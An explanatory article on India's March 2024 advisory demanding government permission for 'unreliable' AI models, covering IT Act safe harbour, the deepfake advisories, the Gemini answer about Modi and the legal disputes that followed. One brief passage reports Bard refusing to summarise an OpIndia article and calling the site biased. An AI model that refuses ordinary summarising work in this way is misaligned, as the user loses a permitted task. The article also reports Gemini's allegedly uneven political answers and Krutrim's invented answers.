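# India's March 2024 AI advisory and the dispute over government permission for AI models

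## Indian platform law and the deepfake advisories of 2023

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users in India. Startups complained that the requirement would hold them back and favour large companies, and critics questioned whether it was legally valid, according to *MeitY Issues AI Advisory for Large Platforms* (2024) by the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but kept most of the other demands, according to Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*.

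India had no AI law, so the ministry based both letters on the rules for social networks, search engines and other companies that carry other people's content. It had already used those rules in late 2023 against deepfakes, which are images, audio or video made or altered with AI to appear real.

MeitY administers the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's main law on online services. Ashwini Vaishnaw was the ministry's cabinet minister at the time, but Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state, a rank below the cabinet, handled most of its public dealings with platforms over deepfakes. He held the meetings, announced the advisories and answered for the ministry in Parliament.

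### Safe harbour and how a company loses it

Section 2(1)(w) of the IT Act defines an intermediary as a person who receives, stores or transmits electronic records on behalf of someone else, or who provides a service concerning those records. In a note for the legal publisher Chambers, Rachael Israel and Deborshi Barat of the law firm S&R Associates include telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, payment sites, online marketplaces, social networks and gaming platforms. The definition does not settle whether a company is an intermediary for answers that its own chatbot writes.

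Companies want the intermediary label because of section 79 of the Information Technology Act. Parliament amended the Act in 2008 to exempt intermediaries from liability for third-party information, according to *Rules and Regulations Review* by the Indian research group PRS Legislative Research. The exemption, which lawyers call safe harbour, has conditions, reproduced in lawx.in's *Section 79 of The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000). The company must either only provide access to a communication system, or not start the transmission, choose its recipient, or select or change its contents. It must also observe due diligence and follow any guidelines that the central government prescribes. The exemption does not apply if the company helped to commit the unlawful act, or if it fails to remove unlawful material quickly once it has actual knowledge of it or the government has notified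 it.

Parliament left the details of due diligence to the government. Section 87(2)(zg), in lawx.in's *Section 87 of The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000), lets it make rules on the guidelines that intermediaries must observe under section 79. The government first made such rules in 2011 and replaced them in February 2021 with MeitY's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021), known as the IT Rules. It amended the IT Rules in October 2022 and April 2023.

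MeitY leaned on one provision above all, Rule 3(1)(b). An intermediary must make reasonable efforts not to host, and to cause its users not to post or share, information that falls into any of eleven classes:

- (i) it belongs to someone else and the user has no right to it;
- (ii) it is obscene, pornographic or paedophilic, invades privacy, harasses on the basis of gender, is racially or ethnically objectionable, encourages money laundering, gambling or harmful online games, or promotes enmity between religious or caste groups with intent to incite violence;
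- (iii) it is harmful to children;
- (iv) it infringes a patent, trademark, copyright or similar right;
- (v) it misleads the recipient about its origin, or knowingly and intentionally communicates misinformation or patently false information;
- (vi) it impersonates another person;
- (vii) it threatens India's unity, security or sovereignty, its friendly relations with other states or public order, incites serious offences, obstructs an investigation or insults another nation;
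- (viii) it contains a virus or other harmful code;
- (ix) it is an online game without the required verification;
- (x) it advertises such a game;
- (xi) it violates any law in force.

This duty grew in stages. Under the 2021 text, a platform only had to tell users in its terms not to post such content. The October 2022 amendment required it to make reasonable efforts to get users to comply, and the April 2023 amendment added that it must also make those efforts "by itself". Even then, the rule required only reasonable efforts, not full compliance by users. Chandrasekhar and his ministry usually described it more strongly, as a flat ban on eleven kinds of content.

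The April 2023 amendment extended clause (v) to any content about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit identified as fake, false or misleading, and this provision was still in the clause in March 2024. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the Editors Guild of India challenged it, and the Bombay High Court struck it down on 20 September 2024, according to Bar and Bench's *Kunal Kamra*. The formal order of 26 September, as reported in Outlook Business' *Bombay HC Calls IT Rules Amendment on Fake News Unconstitutional*, is worded to cover all of clause (v), not only the 2023 addition. The government appealed, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court asked Kamra and the other petitioners to respond, according to The CSR Journal's *Supreme Court Issues Notice to Kunal Kamra and Others* (2026).

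Rule 3 also sets deadlines that depend on who complains. A platform has 36 hours to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice, and 72 hours to resolve most user complaints about content on the list of eleven. It has 24 hours when an individual complains of sexual images or impersonation, "including artificially morphed images". That phrase was the closest the rules came to mentioning deepfakes until February 2026, when the government added a definition of AI-generated content. LexisNexis' *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated, deepfake content* (2026) covers that change.

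Under Rule 7, an intermediary that fails to observe the rules loses the protection of section 79(1) and becomes liable to punishment under any applicable law, including the IT Act and the Indian Penal Code. The rule sets no fine of its own, but without that protection, a prosecutor or an injured person can try to hold the company responsible for what a user posted. Rule 7 leaves open who decides that a company has failed to comply, and whether one lapse removes its protection for everything it hosts.

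### How an advisory differs from a rule

Parliament passes Acts, and the government can make rules only under a power that an Act gives it. The government publishes these rules in the official gazette, and Section 87(3), in the copy at Indian Kanoon, also requires it to lay every rule before both Houses for thirty days. Parliament may then modify or repeal the rule, though PRS Legislative Research's *Parliament to examine rules notified by the government* says this is quite rare and that the committees that review rules are short of resources.

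An advisory is a letter in which a ministry tells companies what it expects of them. It goes through none of this process, and the ministry need not publish it. In December 2023 MeitY declined to share the full text of its deepfake advisory, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023). Whether such a letter can bind anyone became a central dispute in March 2024. The ministry held that its advisories pointed to existing duties under the IT Rules, so a company that ignored them would break the rules and lose its safe harbour.

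### The video of Rashmika Mandanna and the November advisory

As early as February 2023, MeitY wrote to Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and Twitter asking them to remove deepfake imagery within 24 hours of an individual's complaint, according to Inc42's *Rashmika Mandanna’s Fake Video* (2023). Outlook Business' *Centre sends out advisory to social media intermediaries over deepfakes* also gives the February date.

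The ministry returned to the subject because of a clip that put the face of the actor Rashmika Mandanna on a woman entering a lift. The original showed Zara Patel, a British-Indian influencer who had posted it on Instagram on 9 October, according to Scroll's *Centre asks social media platforms to remove deepfake videos within 36 hours* (2023). Mandanna called the fake "extremely scary" on 6 November, and the ministry issued its advisory the next day.

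The ministry addressed the November letter to "significant social media intermediaries", the IT Rules' term for social networks with more than five million registered users in India. FinTech BizNews' *Govt's advisory to social media intermediaries to remove deepfakes* (2023) reproduces most of the official statement. Platforms were to make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes, cause users not to host them, and remove them within 36 hours of a report. The ministry also reminded them of Rule 7. In a later answer to Parliament, MeitY's *Protection Against Deepfake Video Crimes* (2023), it added that platforms "may also" use technology to find violating content, which reads as a suggestion. In the same answer, it cited section 66D of the IT Act, which punishes online cheating by impersonation with up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees.

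Press reports disagreed about the deadline. IANS's *Rashmika deepfake video* gave it as 24 hours, while Deccan Herald's *Rashmika Mandanna deepfake video* gave 36, as the official statement did. The rules contain both limits, and Chandrasekhar conflated them. He told platforms they had 36 hours after a report from "either a user or government authority", but under the rules the 36 hours start from a court order or official notice, and the limit for an impersonated person's complaint is 24 hours. He also called this the second deepfake advisory in six months, though the February letter was almost nine months old. Either he was imprecise about the timing or the press missed another letter.

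### The December advisory

Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned the country about deepfakes on 17 November, and Vaishnaw announced that the government would write regulations on them. JURIST noted that no draft had appeared by late December. At a closed-door meeting on 24 November, Chandrasekhar told companies including Facebook and YouTube that many had still not updated their terms of use to match the 2022 rules, according to two unnamed sources in Dawn's *India asks social media giants to deter deepfakes* (2023). He wanted them to remind users of the prohibitions, for instance at every login. One source said he called this "non-negotiable", and both said he threatened to issue directions if the companies refused. The ministry said afterwards that all the platforms had agreed to align their content guidelines with the rules.

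The ministry followed with a formal letter on 26 December 2023, this time to all intermediaries. Some law-firm notes date it to 23 December, but Mishra reported it as that day's news on the evening of the 26th, in *MeitY issues advisory to curb deepfakes & misinformation on social media*, and the ministry gave the same date to Parliament. The government's press office (PIB) described the letter as the outcome of two meetings with the industry, in *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules*, and Chandrasekhar said it contained procedures the companies had agreed to.

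MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), Chandrasekhar's written answer to the upper house of Parliament on 9 February 2024, lists nine directions. Each appears beside the nearest duty in the IT Rules as they stood at the time.

| Direction of 26 December 2023 | Nearest duty in the IT Rules |
|---|---|
| Ensure that users do not violate Rule 3(1)(b) | Make reasonable efforts to that end |
| Tell users what is prohibited at first registration and regularly, in particular at every login | Inform users of the terms at least once a year |
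| Make users aware of criminal penalties | Warn users at least once a year that they may lose access or content |
| State in the terms of service that platforms must report legal violations to the police | Give information or assistance within 72 hours of a written order |
| Identify and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes | Make reasonable efforts, and remove content after orders or complaints |
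| Let users and victims report violations easily, including inside the app | Publish a complaints procedure and name a grievance officer |
| Obey the Grievance Appellate Committees on time and publish a report | The same duty to comply and report |
| Take additional measures against advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps | Make reasonable efforts against advertisements for impermissible online games |
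| Expect to lose safe harbour for non-compliance | Rule 7 |

The Grievance Appellate Committees are panels, appointed by the central government, that hear appeals from users whose complaints a platform has rejected or ignored.

The press office presented all this as compliance with existing rules, which is accurate for some of the directions. The login reminder went further than the rules, which required a notice once a year. The ministry now asked for one at every login and, in the passage that PIB quotes, whenever a user uploads or shares something. Yet it attached the same penalty to the whole letter. In *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (MeitY, 2024), an answer of 2 February, the ministry told Parliament that intermediaries which failed to observe the due diligence in question would lose their exemption "automatically". The ministry could therefore ask for something new in an advisory and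 still invoke the sanction that Parliament and the IT Rules had attached to existing duties.

### The promise of an AI framework

The answer of 2 February was to Harbhajan Singh, a member of the upper house, who had asked whether the government had any proposal to regulate AI and deepfakes. Chandrasekhar did not answer yes or no. He praised AI's value to the economy, acknowledged its harms, and described the IT Rules and the December advisory. Five days later, MeitY's *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024) gave the lower house much the same reply, but added a description of deepfakes as possible misinformation that someone creates or modifies with AI "to dishonestly or fraudulently deceive" the recipient. The rules themselves did not include this description, which depends on intent.

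The government also planned a larger reform, replacing the IT Act with a Digital India Act. In the Chambers note, Israel and Barat cite 2023 press reports that the new law would set different duties for different kinds of intermediary. They thought it might treat AI tools as a separate category.

On 20 February 2024, Chandrasekhar told a Mumbai conference held by Nasscom, the trade association of India's software industry, that the government would release a draft regulatory framework for AI in June or July, according to PTI's *India to Release Draft AI Regulation Framework by July*. It is less clear whether he meant domestic rules or a set of shared international principles. In Business Standard's *AI framework needs consultative and cooperative approach*, he expects a draft "discussed and debated by June-July" and links it to a summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence,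 an intergovernmental group. Storyboard18's *India pioneering global framework on Gen AI* (2024) reports his argument that no country alone can regulate the harms of the internet, and his proposal that India lead a worldwide effort. International principles would have placed no duties on companies in India until Parliament or the ministry turned them into law.

Inc42 understood him to have promised draft laws. It mentioned the promise days later, when it reported that Chandrasekhar had accused Google's chatbot Gemini of violating the IT Rules with an answer about Modi.

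## The Gemini answer about Modi and the advisory of 1 March 2024

### The exchange on X

An X user posted screenshots of Gemini's answers to similar questions about whether Modi, the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the former US president Donald Trump were fascists. The chatbot described Modi as "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", as quoted in the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*. It cited the Hindu nationalist ideology of his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the party's crackdown on dissent and its use of violence against religious minorities. Scroll reported that the other two answers were more guarded. Gemini called the question about Zelenskyy "complex and highly contested". Asked about Trump, it said that information about elections changes quickly and suggested a Google search.

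The user complained that Google had trained Gemini to treat Americans, their allies and everyone else differently, according to Outlook India's *Govt likely to issue notice to Google*. Sreemoy Talukdar, a journalist with the news website Firstpost, shared the complaint. In a post dated 22 February, which Global Village Space (2024) reproduces, he called Gemini "downright malicious" and asked the government to take note.

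Chandrasekhar replied on 23 February, less than twelve hours later by The Wire's account. NewsDrum (2024) reported that he tagged Google and MeitY and called the answers "direct violations of Rule 3(1)(b)" of the IT Rules and "violations of several provisions of the Criminal code". Banerjee's *AI tool’s reply on PM Narendra Modi has Google in trouble* reports that the ministry planned to send Google a show-cause notice, a formal demand for an explanation.

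Banerjee put the same question to Gemini that evening and got the milder answer that some people accuse Modi of being a fascist "while others defend his policies". Google may already have changed the chatbot, but the difference could also have been due to chance. Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy expert at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, pointed out that language models are not deterministic. A model can give opposite answers to the same prompt at different times because a chatbot usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates.

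One screenshot per leader therefore could not show that Gemini consistently treated Modi more harshly. That would have required asking each question many times and comparing the answers. But chance probably does not explain the whole difference. The reply about Trump reads like a standard message for election topics, and Gemini gave no such message for Modi, whose re-election campaign was about to begin. A few weeks later, Google announced limits on election questions that would also apply in India, according to the Reuters Institute.

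### Google's response and the word "unreliable"

On 24 February a Google spokesperson said the company had "worked quickly to address this issue", according to Outlook Business' *Gemini Not Always Reliable In Responding To Prompts*. The spokesperson described Gemini as a creativity and productivity tool that "may not always be reliable", especially on current events and politics.

Chandrasekhar rejected this the same day. He wrote that India's "Digital Nagriks" (digital citizens) were not to be experimented on with "'unreliable' platforms/algorithms/models", and that "'Sorry Unreliable' does not exempt from law", according to Telangana Today's *‘Digital Nagriks’ not to be experimented with ‘unreliable’ AI models* (2024). The Google statement quoted in the press contained neither "sorry" nor "unreliable". Chandrasekhar had shortened its phrase "may not always be reliable" to "unreliable",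 and six days later his ministry demanded permission for "under-testing / unreliable" models, software and algorithms. The advisory's wording very probably came from Google's defence, through Chandrasekhar's reply.

The evidence for an apology to the government is weaker. On 4 March, Lokmat Times' *Google Apologizes to Indian Govt for Gemini's Unreliable Results on PM Modi* (2024) and The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's Unreliability On PM Modi Query* reported an apology, but both relied on Chandrasekhar's account. He told the Times of India that Google had apologised in reply to a government notice. NDTV wrote the same day that the ministry was still expected to issue a notice, so it is unclear whether Google had received one.

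Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded in an internal memo that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". The Wire presents this as Google giving way to the Indian government. NDTV connects the remark to Gemini's text and image responses more generally. Google had at that time paused the chatbot's images of people because of historical errors. Pichai wrote the memo for employees, so it does not confirm the apology that Chandrasekhar described.

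### Whether the answer broke Rule 3(1)(b)

Chandrasekhar did not say which of the eleven kinds of content in the rule he meant, or which provisions of the criminal code.

Clause (v), on misinformation, fits the answer most closely. Gemini reported an accusation against Modi and attributed it to experts, and people have made that accusation. The Wire overstated the answer when it wrote that Gemini "had said yes" to the question about him. Gemini's sentence about the grounds for the accusation was easier to challenge as false, because it presented the BJP's use of violence against minorities as a fact. Even if a court found that sentence false, the clause would require proof that Google communicated it knowingly and intentionally, which is hard to show for text that a model composed on request.

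Prateek Waghre, who headed the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, considers the clause itself confused. He told the Reuters Institute that the rules do not define misinformation, and that the word generally implies a lack of intent. The 2023 addition on government business required a finding by the official fact-check unit but not intent. Chandrasekhar cited no such finding.

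Other clauses fit less well. Clause (ii), on religious enmity, requires intent to incite violence. Clause (xi), on breaches of other laws, would depend on the criminal provisions that Chandrasekhar did not name.

The X users' underlying complaint was unequal treatment, which the rule does not list. "The IT Rules don't say anything about bias," Waghre said in Scroll's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI*. Chandrasekhar had already interpreted the rule as covering bias in November 2023, when Gemini's predecessor Bard declined to summarise an article from the pro-government website OpIndia and called the site biased and unreliable. Mishra reported at the time that Chandrasekhar said biased AI models violated Rule 3(1)(b) and the companies responsible would get no safe harbour.

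Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the technology policy outlet Medianama, raised a different objection, telling Scroll that a conversation with a chatbot is private and that the person who posts a screenshot makes it public. The answer may still fall under the rule, which covers displaying and transmitting information as well as publishing it.

By 4 March Chandrasekhar was less definite about enforcement. He told NDTV that Google had left itself open to prosecution, but he did not commit the government to prosecuting. He said it was more for users harmed by unlawful content to act, because the government had "limited powers under the law".

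### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

Rule 3(1)(b) binds only intermediaries, so Chandrasekhar's claim also depended on Google being one when Gemini wrote its answer. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, disputed this in Scroll, arguing that the rule deals with third-party information, whereas a chatbot learns from millions of opinions and composes its own response. The words "by itself" in the 2023 amendment weaken the argument that the rule concerns only what users post, but they do not change who counts as an intermediary.

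Rajkotwala and Ghopesh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, read the definition of an intermediary in section 2(1)(w) as a test of functions, so a company can be an intermediary for one service and not for another. They take the phrase "with respect to that record" to require a record that exists independently of the service. X's chatbot Grok may meet this requirement when a user tags it under another person's post, and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus may meet it when it answers a question about a seller's listing, because the post and the listing already exist.

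In their view, safe harbour is a poor fit for a stand-alone chatbot. Only the user's prompt exists before the chatbot responds, and if a prompt were enough, almost any system that processes user input could claim safe harbour. Gemini's answer about Modi came from a stand-alone chatbot.

The best opposing argument is that the user supplies the prompt and the intent, while the company supplies only a tool. The Calcutta High Court considered it in a suit by the online marketplace IndiaMart, which complained that ChatGPT left out links to its site. *ChatGPT Is ‘Originator’, Not ‘Intermediary’ Under IT Act* (Sourav, 2026) reports that Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur refused interim relief on 20 May 2026. His provisional view, according to LiveLaw's *No right to visibility exists on private AI platforms*, was that ChatGPT's "generative qualities" made it an originator, the IT Act's term for the person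 who generates or sends a message. He also acknowledged the argument about prompts. He called the question "complicated and vexed" and left it for trial, according to SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India’s IT Act*.

The government has also not settled whether chatbots are intermediaries. Manish Tewari, a member of the lower house, asked about this and whether the government would issue separate guidelines for AI systems that generate their own content. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and IT, replied in writing on 29 July 2026 that the answer "depends upon the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law (ANI, *AI Safe Harbour Rules*, 2026). He did not classify any particular chatbot, and he promised further consultation but no guidelines.

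That is much more cautious than Chandrasekhar's 2024 post, which treated Google as an intermediary without examining what Gemini did. In practice, MeitY has continued to apply the intermediary rules to chatbots. In January 2026 it sent X a notice over sexually explicit images made with Grok and accused the company of failing in its due diligence, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images*.

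If Google was not an intermediary for Gemini's answer, it did not owe the duties in Rule 3(1)(b), but it had no safe harbour either. A person defamed by the answer, for example, could have tried to hold Google responsible as its author. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh think neither the government nor the company has a reason to raise the question, because doing so would undermine the government's own rules and put the company's immunity at risk. They expect it to come up mainly in private lawsuits, as it did in IndiaMart's.

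### What the ministry asked for on 1 March

The advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), is a two-page letter to "all intermediaries / platforms" from Sandip Chatterjee, coordinator for cyber law at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The ministry did not initially make it public, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Wire. Chatterjee's general instruction is that companies "are hereby advised to also ensure compliance", so even the passages where he wrote "must" are framed as advice.

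| Subject | What the ministry wanted | Operative word |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful content | AI on a platform does not permit users to post or share content listed in Rule 3(1)(b), or to break the IT Act in other ways | "ensure" |
| Bias and elections | The platform's computer systems do not permit any bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of elections | "ensure" |
| Permission | Companies get the government's explicit permission before offering under-testing or unreliable AI models, software or algorithms to users in India | "must" |
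| Labelling | Companies deploy such systems only after labelling their output as possibly fallible or unreliable | "must" |
| Consent popup | Companies use a popup to inform users of this unreliability | "may" |
| Notice to users | Companies tell users that dealing in unlawful information can cost them their content or account and lead to punishment | "must" |
| Synthetic content | Companies label text, audio or video that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake, or embed permanent metadata in it | "advised" |
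| Status report | Companies comply immediately and report on their actions within 15 days | "requested" |

The clause on unlawful content was stricter than the rule it cited, because it required a company to "ensure" a result instead of making reasonable efforts. But it concerned what users do with AI, so it would not clearly have covered the answer about Modi, which was Gemini's own output. The next clause would have been easier to use against Google, because it prohibited "any bias" in any of a platform's computer systems, "including" its AI. The ministry did not define bias.

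The permission requirement extended beyond chatbots to "software(s) or algorithm(s)". The ministry did not define "under-testing" or "unreliable", or explain how to apply for permission. It described the fallibility of AI output as "inherent", which suggests that every generative model could count as unreliable.

The popup was optional and meant to inform. On 2 March, Chandrasekhar went further and advised platforms to "seek consent" from consumers before deploying systems under trial, according to ThePrint's *Govt asks AI platforms to seek approval for deploying under-trial AI*.

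The passage on synthetic content applied where a company's tools let people create or alter material that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake. The label or metadata was to make it possible to tell that the material came from those tools, or to identify the user, the company and the first creator. Read literally, the word "or" meant that a label marking something as AI-made would have been enough. SCC Online summarised the passage more strictly, as requiring identifiers that lead back to the source and the creator.

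Chatterjee also warned that platforms and users who breached the IT Act or the IT Rules faced "potential penal consequences", including prosecution. The news agency PTI, in a report carried by ThePrint, left out the word "potential" and presented the warning as one of criminal action for failing to comply. Under the letter's terms, though, a company that launched a model without permission risked prosecution only if it also broke the Act, the rules or another law.

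### What prompted the advisory

The ministry did not mention Gemini in the letter. It wrote that platforms were failing in their due diligence, and described the letter as a continuation of the December 2023 advisory, which it enclosed. The two documents have consecutive reference numbers and share some content, including the emphasis on Rule 3(1)(b), the warnings to users and the concern with deepfakes. But none of the nine directions that the ministry later listed from the December advisory dealt with government permission, unreliable AI models, bias or elections.

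On 20 February Chandrasekhar was still talking about a draft AI framework for June or July, but ten days later his ministry wanted companies to seek permission immediately. Gemini's answer about Modi came between the two. When Chandrasekhar spoke to the press about the advisory on 2 March, he brought up Gemini himself. He called the episode "very embarrassing" and said that describing a platform as "under trial and unreliable" did not excuse it from prosecution. The ministry had just required permission for almost exactly those two categories.

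Outlook India relays a senior official's remark that the responses about Modi were "the trigger" for the planned notice to Google. The remark was not about the advisory, so it does not settle whether the responses prompted the advisory too.

The response to another chatbot, Krutrim, also suggests that Gemini's answer about Modi prompted the advisory. Krutrim, from the founder of the Indian ride-hailing company Ola, opened to the public on 26 February and soon produced inaccurate and invented answers. It did not attract the same attention as Gemini, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group. If the ministry had been worried mainly about unreliability, Krutrim would have been an obvious example to raise.

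The other explanation is the general election, which ran from 19 April to 1 June. The ministry told platforms not to threaten "the integrity of the electoral process". Cyprus Mail's *India asks tech firms to seek approval before releasing unreliable AI tools* (2024) quotes this phrase alongside a mention of the approaching vote. *India advises pre approval for new AI deployments by tech firms* attributes the government's change of approach to AI-generated campaign advertisements. Chandrasekhar, who was a BJP candidate, had warned about deepfakes at the start of the year. The two explanations are hard to separate, however, because Gemini's answer was about Modi, who was leading the BJP into the election.

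The law firm JSA, in *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models*, describes the letter as both a follow-up to the Gemini row and an extension of the December advisory. This seems right, though each explains a different part of the letter. The ministry would probably have written to platforms about deepfakes again before the election anyway, but the demand for permission is difficult to explain without the Gemini row.

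## Objections and clarifications, 1 to 15 March 2024

### The first reactions

The government had told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law to regulate AI, although MeitY's plans for the Digital India Act mentioned high-risk AI systems. The demand for permission "jolted the industry", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). MeitY officials had met industry experts three days earlier, on 27 February, at a closed-door workshop on harms from synthetic media. The organiser's newsletter, nasscom (2024), describes presentations on detecting such media and tracing its origin but does not mention permission for AI models.

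The best-known objections came from the United States. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory "a bad move by India". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called it a "travesty" and "anti innovation", according to CoinGeek's *India exempts startups in new regulation on releasing AI tools to public*.

Pratik Desai, the founder of KissanAI, which built an agricultural language model called Dhenu, doubted that officials could find workable criteria for evaluating such models. In KNN India's *Start-ups Red-flag Prior Govt Approval For AI Deployment; Dub Move Anti-Innovation* (2024), he warns of a "License Raj 2.0" that would benefit a select few. The original License Raj was a system of government permits that controlled much of Indian industry until the reforms of 1991. In the same report, the lawyer Ashish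 K Singh predicts that companies might develop AI products overseas to get around strict rules. Moving development overseas would not have avoided this advisory, which covered whatever companies made available to users in India.

Tanuj Bhojwani, head of the Indian initiative People+AI, said investor confidence had suffered and some deals were being delayed while Western partners waited for clarity. Inc42's *Is India Ready To Foster The GenAI Revolution?* reports this without naming a deal or giving a figure, so the size of the effect is unknown.

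Developers, founders, lawyers and policy analysts in The Fifth Elephant, a technology community, compiled a list of nine concerns for the ministry. In Hasgeek's *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY's Advisory*, they asked for a later deadline, a public consultation and an official clarification. The advisory also had some support. CeRAI's *Beyond the AI advisory* described it as "timely" because it tried to contain premature launches, algorithmic bias and deepfakes, but the paper also called for more consultation.

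### What the ministers said on 4 March

On 2 March Chandrasekhar denied that the government wanted to take control. He told reporters that simply allowing every platform onto the internet was not healthy, according to ThePrint. Two days later he narrowed the demand, posting on X that the advisory was aimed at "significant platforms", that only large platforms needed permission and that this would "not apply to startups", as LatestLY (2024) reported. He called permission, labelling and consent an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue.

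In a second post that day, Chandrasekhar wrote that platforms already faced legal consequences if they enabled or directly produced unlawful content. He recommended labelling and explicit consent as protection, and added that a major platform should also get permission before deploying "error prone platforms". The letter had said that companies "must" have permission, but he now presented permission as a way to reduce their legal risk. He also blamed the "noise and confusion" on people who should know better, according to *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024).

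Also on 4 March, Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister, said that the advisory was not binding but that no untested AI model could be made public, according to Rediff's *AI Model Testing*. Without naming Google, he complained that some people had apologised for not testing a model properly before releasing it. He described the advisory as a request to "test your model before launching". The advisory would apply to social media platforms but not to healthcare or agriculture platforms, according to Inc42's *Amid Outcry From Startups, Centre Exempts Healthcare, Agri Platforms*.

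The ministers had announced different exemptions, one based on company size and the other on sector. A large company's medical chatbot would be exempt under Vaishnaw's version but not under Chandrasekhar's. Neither exemption appears in the letter, which was addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms".

The terms of the startup exemption were also undefined. The Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian research group, argued that almost any AI firm could call itself a startup and that a large platform could move its AI work into a new company. Communications Today's *Govt’s AI advisory sparks expert discontent, urges clarity* reports this argument. Sinha assumed that by "significant platforms" Chandrasekhar meant significant social media intermediaries, the large social networks that the ministry had addressed in November 2023. That category covers services that mainly connect users with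 each other. A stand-alone chatbot does not do this, so Sinha's reading might have exempted Gemini, the product that started the dispute.

### The legal weight of a minister's post

Tripathy (2024), in the law-firm commentary *Analysis*, says Chandrasekhar's posts had no statutory effect but showed what the ministry intended. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that he posted them from a personal account. Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* notes that the ministry had not yet issued a formal clarification or amended the letter.

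Like the posts, the letter did not have the force of a rule, so a startup could reasonably treat the posts as a guide to how the ministry would behave. The posts gave the startup much less protection against anyone else, because neither a court nor a user who sued over a chatbot's answer would have to follow them.

### Whether the ministry could require permission

No provision of the IT Act expressly lets the government license AI models. Sinha notes that the letter cited no law giving the ministry power to demand prior approval, and Tripathy says the demand was arguably an overreach for the same reason. JSA considered Rule 13 of the IT Rules, which concerns guidance and advisories to publishers, as a possible basis, but found it unclear whether the ministry could use it for AI. The firm adds that Indian courts have repeatedly held that advisories are not binding.

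The advisory was not a notification or direction under the Act, according to BTG Advaya's *India's IT Ministry Issues 'Advisory' On AI Products* (2024). The ministry's best reply would have been that testing an AI model before release is part of an intermediary's due diligence. But sections 79 and 87 of the Act let the government make rules on due diligence, and the advisory was only a letter. A rule based on section 79 would also have been open to challenge if the government applied it to AI companies that are not intermediaries.

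Chandrasekhar's phrase "insurance policy" suggested that the ministry needed no new power because it was only offering companies protection. Sinha asks what law allows the government to protect a platform that is supposedly breaking the law, and why startups should be denied the protection if it is real. Under Section 79, government permission is neither a condition of safe harbour nor a substitute for its conditions. A company with permission might have avoided action by the ministry, but consumers could still have sued it.

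The ministry's later proposal also weakens the case that its advisories were binding in 2024. In 2026 it published draft amendments that would require intermediaries to comply with its advisories as part of their due diligence. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026) reproduces the text and asks the ministry to withdraw it. The ministry would hardly need such a rule if companies already had to obey advisories. The draft would also require every advisory to state its legal basis and be consistent with the Act, and the permission clause of 1 March would have had difficulty meeting either condition.

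### How a non-binding advisory puts pressure on companies

A company could still have good reason to follow the advisory, because ignoring it could also breach the company's due diligence obligations, as Tripathy explains about the 15 March version.

Suppose a social network ignores the advisory and gives its users an experimental image generator. A user makes and posts a deepfake of an election candidate, who sues the network. The network claims safe harbour. The candidate's lawyers reply that the ministry had warned the network about this risk, so it failed to make reasonable efforts to prevent unlawful content.

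The network might well win in court, because the IT Rules do not say that reasonable efforts include government permission. But it would be risking its safe harbour, which protects it from liability for what users post, so it might prefer to delay the image generator in India. The threat of losing safe harbour is strongest for companies that host a lot of material from users, and weaker for a company that offers only a stand-alone chatbot, which may have no safe harbour to lose.

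Large companies also deal with the government on other matters. In the first days of March, Google was in a dispute with Indian startups whose apps it had removed from its app store over unpaid fees. Vaishnaw told the company to support India's startups and said he had spoken to it four or five times in one day, according to The Wire (2024). Nothing shows that the government linked this dispute to the advisory, but a company in Google's position would have had reason to avoid a second dispute with the same minister.

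### Undefined terms and a missing procedure

The advisory does not define "under-testing" or "unreliable", and Sinha writes that neither term has a clearly accepted meaning in the scientific literature, which makes meaningful compliance "almost impossible". Tripathy adds that India had no testing standard, certification or recognised laboratory that could show that a model was reliable. IPRMENTLAW (2024) also interprets the restriction as covering all AI.

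"Platform" is not a term in the IT Act or the IT Rules. Tripathy gives the example of an online shop that sells its own stock, which people would call a platform although it is not an intermediary. "Indian Internet" raises a similar problem, because a developer abroad who publishes a model for anyone to download also makes it available in India, perhaps without intending to.

The ministry could have defended the term "under-testing" by appealing to its ordinary meaning. A company usually knows whether it is still testing a product, and many companies label such products experimental or beta. Vaishnaw's explanation fits this reading. But this reading would have given companies an incentive to drop the label and declare testing finished, which would leave users less informed. It also does not explain "unreliable", which the letter listed as an alternative to "under-testing".

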